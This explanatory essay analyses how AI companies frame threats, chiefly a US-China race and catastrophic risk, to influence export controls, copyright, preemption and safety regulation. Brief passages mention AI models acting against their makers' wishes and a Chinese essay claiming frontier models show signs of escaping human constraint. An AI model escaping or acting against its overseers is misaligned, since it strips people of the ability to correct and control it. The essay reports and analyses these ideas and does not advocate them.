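# How AI companies shape threat perceptions and policy through strategic narrative

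## What is a strategic narrative, and why would an AI company need one?

In political science, a strategic narrative is a story about who the actors are, what threatens them and what must be done, told to shape how others act. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies have reason to tell such stories because governments decide much of what they can do. Officials determine whether a chip can be sold abroad and how soon a data centre gets electricity. Courts and legislatures settle who pays when an AI system does harm, and defence ministries choose whose software to buy. Like firms in every industry, AI companies argue for the decisions they prefer, often by warning of a danger, such as a rival country pulling ahead or the technology slipping out of human control.

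### Narratives and frames

In *Strategic narrative*, Roselle, Miskimmon and O'Loughlin (2014) use the concept to explain how states influence one another without force. Drawing on the literary theorist Kenneth Burke, they divide a narrative into actors, a setting, a conflict and a resolution. Their examples come from diplomacy, but the scheme also fits companies. Suppose a firm wants quick approval for a power line to its data centre. Its executives could present the line as a local planning matter, or they could cast American and Chinese laboratories as the actors, a technological contest as the setting, the threat of defeat as the conflict and the power line as the resolution. An official who accepts the second version will find it much harder to refuse the permit.

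Roselle and colleagues also distinguish narratives about how the world works, what a nation stands for, and why a particular policy is needed. Narratives at one level can change those at the others. The arguments US officials made for aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947, and in a 1950 strategy paper on the Soviet threat, helped build the wider story of a world split in two, which then limited what later governments could choose. *Forging the World*, a companion book by Miskimmon, O'Loughlin and Roselle, describes strategic narratives as tools for promoting interests by managing expectations. That description suits AI well, since much of the argument about AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

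A speaker cannot invent a narrative from nothing, and people may reject even a polished one if it conflicts with events they have lived through. A company may also spread a story without anyone accepting it. Roselle and colleagues therefore study the formation, projection and reception of a narrative separately, with different methods for each.

A frame is smaller than a narrative. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more salient to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news. Reporters identified a foreign civil war as the problem and communist rebels as its cause, condemned the rebels' atheistic aggression, and presented US support for the other side as the remedy.

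Wording alone can have a large effect on people's choices. Entman cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. About 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under the certain option, only 22% chose it.

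A speaker's omissions matter as much as what they say. Entman notes that before the 1991 Gulf War, American leaders argued over whether to fight soon or try sanctions first, and hardly anyone proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Similarly, a speaker who frames AI purely as a contest with China can leave out the questions it raises about privacy or jobs without having to deny them. But Entman also cautions that finding a frame in a text does not establish that it influenced the audience, because readers bring their own beliefs.

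### How people judge a threat

The political scientist J. David Singer proposed a formula for perceived threat in a 1958 paper on disarmament, to which Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traced a rule of thumb that defence analysts still use:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Because the formula multiplies capability by intent, the threat is zero if either is zero. Greenhough observes that the Soviet threat ended with the fall of the Soviet Union, which removed the intent while the weapons remained. Neither quantity has natural units, but relative changes still matter. If officials raise their estimate of a rival's hostile intent from one in ten to three in ten, the perceived threat triples even if the rival has acquired no new weapons. Officials can apply the formula to a state that might use AI or to an AI system itself. For an AI system, "intent"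 has to mean what its users want to do with it, or its own tendency to act against its makers' instructions.

Narrative can influence both estimates. Nobody can observe intent directly, and Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argued that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to it. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) contested this in replies published as *Correspondence*. But even if only a milder version of Rosato's view is right, officials still have to choose between interpretations of the same evidence.

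Capability is easier to measure in principle, but governments hide their weapons programmes and AI companies keep much about their models private. A company knows what data went into a model, how the model did in internal tests and what the next one can do. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes how the industry's control of data, computing power, expertise and funding makes it hard for outsiders to do critical research without its involvement. The paper lists the selective publication of internal findings as one source of bias.

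*Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (Kaufmann, 2004) examines how the Bush administration won support for invading Iraq. The White House controlled the intelligence agencies, so it could publicise favourable analyses and withhold others. The public also gave it more credence than its critics, however good the critics' evidence was. An AI company has weaker versions of both advantages. It cannot classify a rival's findings, but it decides which of its own to release, and people tend to defer to those who built the technology.

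Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports. Kaufmann offers four signs of it:

- claims beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- a run of worst-case claims on matters that have little to do with one another
- double standards in weighing evidence
- circular reasoning, as when officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostility as evidence of hidden weapons and the weapons as evidence of hostility

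The first sign is difficult to apply to AI because disinterested experts can be hard to find. Many of the people who know most about the leading models work for the companies that sell them.

Exaggeration also has innocent causes. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) sets out four types of explanation. Realists think leaders reasonably prepare for the worst when they cannot know an adversary's plans. Psychologists point to errors such as reading a rival's arms purchases as aggression and one's own as self-defence. Constructivists point to national identity and shared norms. Only scholars of domestic politics emphasise leaders, agencies and lobbies that benefit from alarm. Hindsight can also make a forecast look exaggerated even if it was reasonable at the time.

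Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the concept of securitization. In their account, a speaker securitizes an issue by presenting it as a matter of survival that justifies exceptional measures outside normal politics. The attempt fails unless the audience agrees. A charge of threat inflation depends on whether the danger is real, which securitization scholars do not try to establish.

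*‘Securitization’ revisited* explains that agreement is difficult to measure, partly because there may be several audiences. Tony Blair never persuaded the British public of the case for invading Iraq in 2003, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough. For AI, the relevant audience may likewise be a few dozen legislators and officials. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review, He and Heeks (2025) concluded that state actors and policy commentators had largely driven that narrative by securitizing AI. Critics cited in the review hold that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and serves technology firms and defence contractors. If He and Heeks are right, companies benefit from a narrative that was largely driven by others.

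### What the companies want from government

A company seeking public money or legal protection needs a reason other than its own profit, one that officials can repeat to voters. Birhane and colleagues coded 100 news articles for signs of corporate influence over AI rules and the arguments that accompanied them. The most frequent arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Because they counted what journalists reported, their results cannot measure how often such arguments work.

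Birhane and colleagues group the large firms together as "Big AI". For some purposes that is reasonable, but the firms want different things.

| Kind of company | What government can give | What government can cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google) | Contracts; quick energy permits; freedom to train on copyrighted work; one federal rule in place of many state laws; chip controls that slow foreign rivals | Liability for harm; compulsory tests before release; payments to copyright holders |
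| Chipmakers (Nvidia, AMD) | Support for building data centres, which buy their chips; help with sales abroad | Export controls, which close off foreign customers |
| Defence software firms (Palantir, Anduril) | Larger military budgets; purchasing rules that favour new suppliers | Limits on surveillance or autonomous weapons; lost contracts |
| Investors (Andreessen Horowitz and other venture capital firms) | Light rules for start-ups; easy mergers and stock market listings | Compliance costs that young companies cannot carry |

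These companies' interests differ most clearly over export controls, which are government limits on selling goods such as advanced chips abroad. If the US bans chip sales to China, Nvidia loses customers, while an American model developer may be shielded from Chinese competitors. The developer can therefore benefit from an alarming account of Chinese progress that supports tighter controls. Nvidia benefits more from an account in which America stays ahead by selling its technology everywhere. A defence software firm can profit from either account, as long as the military budget grows. Some companies also have a stake in more than one of these businesses. Google designs its own chips, and both Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic.

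Regulation can also benefit the companies it covers. A developer with a large safety staff may be able to meet a testing rule at little expense, while the same rule deters smaller rivals. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had complied, presumably because the expense now kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that inertia or public support could explain the rule's survival equally well. The same doubt applies when an AI company asks for regulation of its own industry.

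People who benefit from a policy also tend to be better organised than those who pay for it. A chapter on threat inflation published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, applies this to national security, where a few interests get the benefits of expansive policies and the costs are spread thinly over everyone. The chapter adds that reactions to new threats are often slow, so the same politics that inflate old dangers may also cause new ones to be neglected.

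### Truth, belief and gain

Arguments about corporate influence often run together three questions. Is the claim true? Does the speaker believe it? Does the speaker gain from it?

The case for war with Iraq shows how the answers can differ. Officials said that Hussein was close to having nuclear weapons and that nothing could deter him. Kaufmann writes that virtually none of the administration's claims held up. The claims also served a purpose, since the president and his senior officials had wanted regime change since early 2001. It is harder to tell whether they believed what they said. One unnamed official told a reporter that they had not lied and that "it was just a matter of emphasis". Thrall and Cramer describe how people who need to justify a decision can come to sincerely believe whatever supports it. Kenneth Pollack, an analyst outside the administration, also argued that Hussein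 was beyond deterrence, and won over moderates and liberals who distrusted the White House. In 1999 he had co-written that there was no better alternative to containing Iraq. His claim was as weak as the administration's, but he may have had different reasons for making it.

Whether a company gains from a warning is usually easier to document than whether the warning is correct or whether the company believes it, because gain can be traced through contracts, share prices and lobbying records. Evidence of gain doesn't show whether the warning is correct or sincere, and a company can profit from one that is entirely correct. Belief is the hardest to establish. It usually takes private documents that contradict public statements, as it did with the tobacco and oil companies.

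### When influence becomes capture

Lobbying is lawful, and in the United States the Constitution protects the right to petition the government. It is also often useful, because a legislator drafting a rule on how to test AI models ought to hear from people who have tested some. Influence is improper when a speaker knowingly deceives officials, hides who is paying, or offers a private reward for a public decision. It is harmful when the resulting policy serves the company at the public's expense. This can happen even when the lobbyist is honest, and a dishonest lobbyist may fail to change policy at all.

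Scholars call the harmful result regulatory capture. They usually trace the idea to the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that his article never used the phrase. Stigler inferred a law's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss reject that inference because almost any regulation makes somebody better off. They define capture as an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

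To establish capture, an investigator has to define the public interest in a way that others could refute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry, and show that the industry deliberately acted in ways that plausibly caused part of the shift. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest be inferred from the statutes elected legislators have passed. That method offers little guidance on advanced AI, because American legislators have written little law on it so far. Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, in which the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced. They suspect that some weak capture is common.

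Carpenter and Moss argue that a famous 1892 letter falls short of their standard for proving regulatory capture, because it shows only what one interested observer expected to happen. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the federal commission regulating railroads. Olney wrote that the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the industry had captured the commission.

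## What do AI companies say the threat is, and what do they ask for?

American AI companies mainly warn governments that China could overtake the United States in AI and that AI systems could cause a catastrophe, through misuse or by escaping human control. Several companies issue both warnings, even though the first gives governments a reason to hurry and the second a reason to slow down.

### How the race narrative grew

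The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are in a contest over AI that one of them will win. It took hold in Washington after 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the narrative from that point. Much of the article is based on *When the Chips are Down* (2026), a paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, one of whom also wrote the article.

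Companies began early to cite competition with China when seeking government money or lighter regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American firms fall behind Chinese ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company and defence supplier Scale AI, later told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Scale AI won a $249 million defence deal in 2022.

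In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. A federal commission on AI and national security had asked for tighter limits on the equipment a year earlier. ChatGPT came out the following month. Officials then grew more worried about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can, and about China building it first.

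On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office and revoked Biden's executive order on AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model roughly as good as some leading American ones. People drew opposite lessons from it. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said R1 showed that Trump was right to scrap an order that had "hamstrung" American companies. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* noted that DeepSeek had used chips obtained before the export controls began, and argued for stronger controls on that basis. Other commentators, whom He and Heeks cite, saw R1 as a sign that China might catch up despite the controls.

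The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by stating that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Its title refers to winning the race, but the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI’s Great Power Paradox* counts only three substantive references to China in the plan. By 2026 the government was also licensing sales of powerful chips to China, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites as a sign that Washington has not consistently acted as if it were racing. Whether China has been racing is also disputed.

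### Did officials or companies lead?

He and Heeks attribute the larger role to officials and security analysts. They reviewed 62 academic publications, along with documents from government agencies, congressional commissions and think tanks. The writers who accepted the idea of an "AI cold war" relied mostly on official statements. Trump's first National Security Strategy called China a "strategic competitor" in 2017, the FBI warned of Chinese cyber-attacks and spying that used AI, and a 2023 Pentagon strategy sought lasting battlefield superiority through AI. An article summarised by the British International Studies Association likewise finds that the American narrative centres on winning, or at least not losing.

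The 2022 chip controls are good evidence for this view. Nvidia lost a large part of a major market because of them, which is hard to explain if the industry was dictating policy. Transformer credits much of the work to a few people who had spent time at a think tank and a White House office. But it also lists outside influences on the Biden team, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded both OpenAI and some of the think tanks. The article discloses that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder.

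He and Heeks's method also has limits. They searched for the phrase "AI cold war", which a general is more likely to use than a company seeking relief from copyright law, and they included academic work only through 2024, before the heaviest corporate lobbying. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the story of a race to superintelligence almost entirely to "US-associated actors", a term that could include officials as well as executives.

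The two accounts fit together fairly well if the idea of a rivalry came from officials and companies then used it. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". That would only work on people who were already worried about China.

### The race to AGI

In one version of the race, the winner is whoever builds AGI first. This argument holds only if AGI is near, arrives suddenly, and gives the first country to build it lasting dominance over the others. If AGI is thirty years away, China has time to build its own chip industry, and export controls achieve little. If it arrives gradually, the runner-up can copy the leader. And if the lead gives no lasting power, finishing six months behind is only a commercial setback.

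In his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that allied democracies build up AI quickly while denying rivals the best chips. They would then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for moving towards liberal democracy, and back the offer with the threat of a stronger, AI-equipped military. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the same year for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power supply.

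Anthropic's case for chip controls rests on a calculation about time. It assumes that the computing power of the best chips doubles every two years. If a rival can buy nothing newer than the chips of a given year, then after *t* years its chips are worse by a factor of

gap per chip = 2^(t/2)

The gap is twofold after two years and eightfold after six. A rival can partly make up for this by using more chips and more electricity, so the controls raise its costs without stopping it. The formula assumes that the rival's own chips don't improve and that smugglers bring in few new ones.

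### The diffusion race

Several officials in the second Trump administration doubted that AGI was close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea that it was imminent a distraction. They therefore needed a definition of victory other than reaching AGI first, and David Sacks defined it as a world that runs on the American "technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models.

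Nvidia argued along the same lines. It said that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", and Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The underlying argument is that a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, whereas Chinese developers who keep using American chips have less reason to pay for alternatives. This argument supports fewer limits on exports and more government help with sales abroad.

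The weak point in the case for selling chips to China is that Beijing may pay for a domestic chip industry whether or not Nvidia is allowed to sell, because it already regards dependence on American technology as a danger. In that case, the sales would give Chinese laboratories more computing power without delaying their independence. Part of the disagreement between the AGI race and diffusion race narratives is therefore about a factual question, how much access to American chips slows Chinese chipmaking, which neither Nvidia's slogans nor Anthropic's calculations settle.

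### Anthropic and Nvidia on chip sales to China

Anthropic and Nvidia have argued for opposite policies since at least January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration proposed the "diffusion rule", a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations* reports that Anthropic supported the rule and asked for more enforcement money, while Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with it.

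On 14 May 2026 Anthropic returned to the subject with *2028*, a policy paper that warned of AI powerful enough to "alter the balance of power among nations". The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* summarises the paper's two scenarios. In the good one, Washington closes the gaps in its controls and American models keep a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the bad one, Chinese laboratories nearly catch up, Beijing expands surveillance, and data centres using chips from the Chinese firm Huawei win customers around the world.

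Anthropic asked for action on three fronts:

- tighter limits on chip exports and on Chinese use of American chips through foreign data centres
- laws against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one
- support for exporting American AI infrastructure to the rest of the world

Anthropic had evidence for the second request. In February it had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic also had a commercial motive, since the companies it accused were competitors. *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests* (Tang and Hu, 2026) made that complaint in a Chinese state newspaper, which has interests of its own. The paper appeared during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip controls.

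A forecast cited in Anthropic's paper weakens both Anthropic's and Nvidia's warnings. It puts Huawei's total computing capacity at about 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, Huawei is too small to replace Nvidia soon, as Nvidia says it might. Huawei also seems unlikely to supply data centres around the world by 2028, as in Anthropic's bad scenario, unless the trend reverses.

By then the policy had moved in Nvidia's favour. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 his administration began considering applications case by case. The change followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to a Reuters report republished by Ya Libnan as *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's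 exit* (2026) explains that the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the official in charge of export licensing had pressed staff to approve sales faster.

On 17 November 2026, days after Huang resigned, his interim successor Colette Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia still had the government's approval. Kress gave no reason for the halt. Washington had issued new export rules the day before, but it would be a guess to say that the rules or Anthropic's arguments caused it.

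### "Regulation lets China win"

Chipmakers and model developers disagree about exports, but many of them argue that American rules slow American companies but not Chinese ones, so each new rule helps China. Zuckerberg made this argument in 2018. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill on testing powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, made the same argument against state AI laws in general.

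Legislators from both parties now talk in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a May 2025 Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, a witness, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper argues that talk of an arms race has led to a "deregulation sacrifice", in which the country gives up domestic protections in the hope of winning abroad.

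The strength of the argument depends on how long a rule delays a company and how long the American lead is, but people who make the argument seldom give these figures. If a safety test delayed each release by a month, it would use up all of a one-month lead but only a twelfth of a one-year lead, which many people would accept in order to catch a dangerous fault. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI said that the lead was "not wide and is narrowing", but did not say how long it was.

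The argument also depends on Chinese companies escaping the rules. A state can apply its law to any company that sells there, but it may struggle to enforce it against a firm with no American staff or assets. OpenAI made the narrower claim that state laws are easier to enforce against domestic companies. That is probably true, but it supports better enforcement as much as it supports fewer laws.

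### Democratic against authoritarian AI

OpenAI and Anthropic also describe the contest as one between political systems. In this account, AI reflects the values of the government it was made under, and the country whose systems spread furthest will decide how free other people are. The fear has some basis. OpenAI noted that Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to hand over user data, and Anthropic warned that governments could use AI to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale.

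OpenAI defines "democratic AI" as a free market, freedom for developers and users to direct their tools under clear standards, and a ban on governments using AI to amass power or control their citizens. The first two are close to what any software company would want from its regulators.

The policy OpenAI based on this definition sorts countries into three tiers. Those that commit to democratic AI principles could buy American technology freely, with no cap on computing power. Those with a record of letting restricted chips leak to China would face tighter security rules, and China and its partners could buy nothing. A country enters the middle tier for leaking chips, whatever its politics, so an undemocratic government that guarded its chips well and signed up to the principles could apparently join the top tier. In the same passage, OpenAI adapted terms from sales planning to distinguish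 the whole market it could in theory sell to from the part that preferred to build on "democratic rails".

### OpenAI's five requests

OpenAI brought most of these arguments together in March 2025, when the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for advice on its coming Action Plan. The submission by OpenAI (2025), which Chris Lehane, its vice president of global affairs, signed, runs to 15 pages. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found one in every policy proposal. OpenAI gave other reasons too:

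| What OpenAI asked for | How it brought in China | Its other reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal protection from state AI laws for companies that join a voluntary partnership with the government | State laws burden American firms and are harder to enforce against Chinese ones | States had introduced 781 AI bills that year, a "patchwork" that slows innovation |
| Export rules that shut China out but lift limits on friendly countries | American systems must spread before Chinese ones do | A larger market for American companies |
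| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Chinese developers will use the same material regardless | Training makes something new and does not replace the original |
| Public finance, quicker permits and new power lines for data centres | Investors' money will otherwise go to projects that Beijing backs | Jobs, and transmission lines that can take ten years or more to build |
| Faster government buying of AI, including models trained on classified data | China has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military | Security approval takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three in the private sector |

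Some of the requests would make sense even without competition from China, since an official could want to shorten a ten-year wait for a power line anyway. In these cases the competition mainly adds urgency, though OpenAI also used it to justify exceptional measures. The company suggested a national security waiver from environmental review, and use of the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industrial output in the national interest, to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers.

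OpenAI's copyright request relies far more on China. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) highlighted this connection on the day of the submission. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers had unfettered access to data and American companies lost "fair use" access, meaning the right to use protected work without permission, "the race for AI is effectively over". It presented the choice as free use or no use, and its copyright proposals never mention that companies could pay for licences. Licences would cost OpenAI money and might slow it down, but it would still have data.

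Other details would favour leading companies. OpenAI suggested that a supplier might qualify for quicker security approval partly by having its own model in the top 20 of a recognised benchmark. OpenAI met this condition easily, but a new firm might not. Its proposed partnership was voluntary, but members would receive liability protection, including from state rules on the security of frontier models.

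OpenAI's letter also repeated what officials had already said. It begins by quoting Trump's order on "America's global dominance", which supports the view that companies follow the government's story at least as often as they write it. The Action Plan, published four months later, called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster infrastructure projects, less state regulation and quicker government purchasing. In another letter to the same White House office that October, OpenAI (2025) said it was pleased with the plan. The plan overlaps heavily with OpenAI's requests, but the administration had favoured most of these policies before it asked for advice.

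*AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the merging of economic and security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. OpenAI's list fits that description, but the institute's wider claim is harder to test because the government also wanted data centres for its own reasons.

### Catastrophic risk from the companies' own models

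The companies also warn about the products they sell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework for handling severe dangers, such as a model that helps someone build a chemical weapon or acts against its makers' wishes. These frameworks rely on "if-then" commitments, under which the company adds specified safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic has also published a proposal for how governments should address catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

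Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that this kind of safety work can hold off regulation even if it is useful. They adapt an idea from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who showed how programmers could use code to reduce the burden of obeying the law, either by avoiding a rule or by changing it. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough for the public to trust voluntary commitments, but describe the science of testing as too young to put into law. OpenAI told US officials in 2023 that such testing was "nascent", and in 2024 Amodei wrote of SB 1047 that the state of the science was a reason "not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then strengthens the voluntary system, while binding rules are postponed until the science is ready.

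The two positions can be consistent. A company may reasonably act on a rough test because it can revise the test next month, while a legislator may hesitate to fix the same test in a statute for ten years. Yew and Judge do not say that the safety methods fail or that the companies are lying. They rely largely on public statements, which cannot show what legislators would have passed otherwise. In their clearest case, Google asked the European Union to leave openly released software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was important to innovation, and the final law exempted much of it.

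The warning about catastrophe also conflicts with the race narrative. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) observes that the first calls for slowing down and cooperating with other countries, while the second calls for speeding up alone, and that many leading figures want to believe both. It says the two collided in June and July 2026. On 11 June, Amodei published an essay on how governments should respond to fast-moving AI. The next day, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order came too soon after the essay to be a plausible response to it. Still, Anthropic had asked Washington to keep advanced AI from a foreign rival, and now faced restrictions on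 its own sales abroad.

The two warnings would be easier to reconcile if the leading laboratories in both countries accepted a common limit on how capable their models could be, since none of them would then lose ground by holding back. Any such limit needs a yardstick. One candidate is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in a test passage and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A limit on ability would therefore be a minimum perplexity. This measure is attractive partly because a laboratory can calculate it for any language model without having to agree on which human skills matter.

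But the measure would be easy to game. A laboratory could, for instance, make its model look weaker than it is by leaving text resembling the test passage out of the training data. A limit on perplexity alone could also push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This can make the model much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text.

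A limit is far less of a burden on a laboratory if every other laboratory accepts it too, so a company could sincerely propose a shared limit and still gain from it. If governments didn't enforce the limit, it would have the weakness Yew and Judge see in voluntary commitments. If it bound only American laboratories, it would face the objection technology companies have made since 2018, that such limits help China.

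## Are the threats real, and how can an outsider tell a warning from a sales pitch?

China and the United States plainly compete over AI, but the race narrative usually also holds that Beijing is trying to build AGI first, that Chinese companies are close enough to succeed, and that the winner would keep its advantage. Someone could accept any one of these claims and reject the others, and the quality of the evidence for them varies a good deal.

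### What Beijing is aiming for

China's main AI strategy is a plan for using the technology. In its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the State Council told ministries and provinces to spread AI through virtually every industry by 2035. It wants AI devices and software agents to pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to SESEC's *China Officially Released “AI+” Action Plan*. Transformer pointed out that the document mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government does mention general AI but promises only to "explore development paths" for it.

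Spending points the same way. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion when Transformer compared it with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. Alvin Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts American technology firms' commitments to AI at more than $800 billion a year from 2025 to 2027. American firms control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool its computing power, as a state programme to build AGI would need to do. It has also required Chinese companies to get approval before buying Nvidia's H200 chips. A government intent on reaching AGI first would be unlikely to do that, but one that cared most about ending its dependence on American suppliers might.

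Chinese companies are more ambitious than the state's plans suggest. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and concludes that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. The state's public plans are also imperfect evidence, because they would leave out any secret programme.

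In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026), which said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraint. It added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Only two months earlier, Beijing had dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

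As jacquesthibs cautions, the essay may express the journal's own view, and it contains no call to slow down. Qing Yuan attached a list of policies to the warning, much as American companies do. The essay blamed "certain countries" for splitting the AI supply chain with export controls, and promoted a new international AI organisation that China had backed in Shanghai. Still, Qing Yuan argued that no country could contain such dangers alone, which is an odd thing to publish if the Party expects superintelligence to bring it lasting dominance.

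### How far behind China is

In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested. CAISI put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

The method comes from school examinations. CAISI treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimated the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together:

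P(model *i* solves task *j*) = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here θ is ability, δ is difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. CAISI fitted this to 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each 200 points on its scale triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high (3^2.3). DeepSeek V4 Pro most resembled GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

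In DeepSeek's own results, its model matched American models that were only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference from CAISI's results. On a 2025 mathematics competition, DeepSeek's model scored 96% and GPT-5.5 scored 99%. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even without meaning to, and they choose which results to publish. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw any scores.

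Others think the gap is smaller. Graylin estimates it at two to three months, based partly on usage figures, which reflect price as well as ability. In *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, Zhou Li (2026) notes that a newer Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, ranked fourth of 189 models in an independent comparison after its release in July. The gap may therefore have narrowed since CAISI's test, although American companies have also released stronger models.

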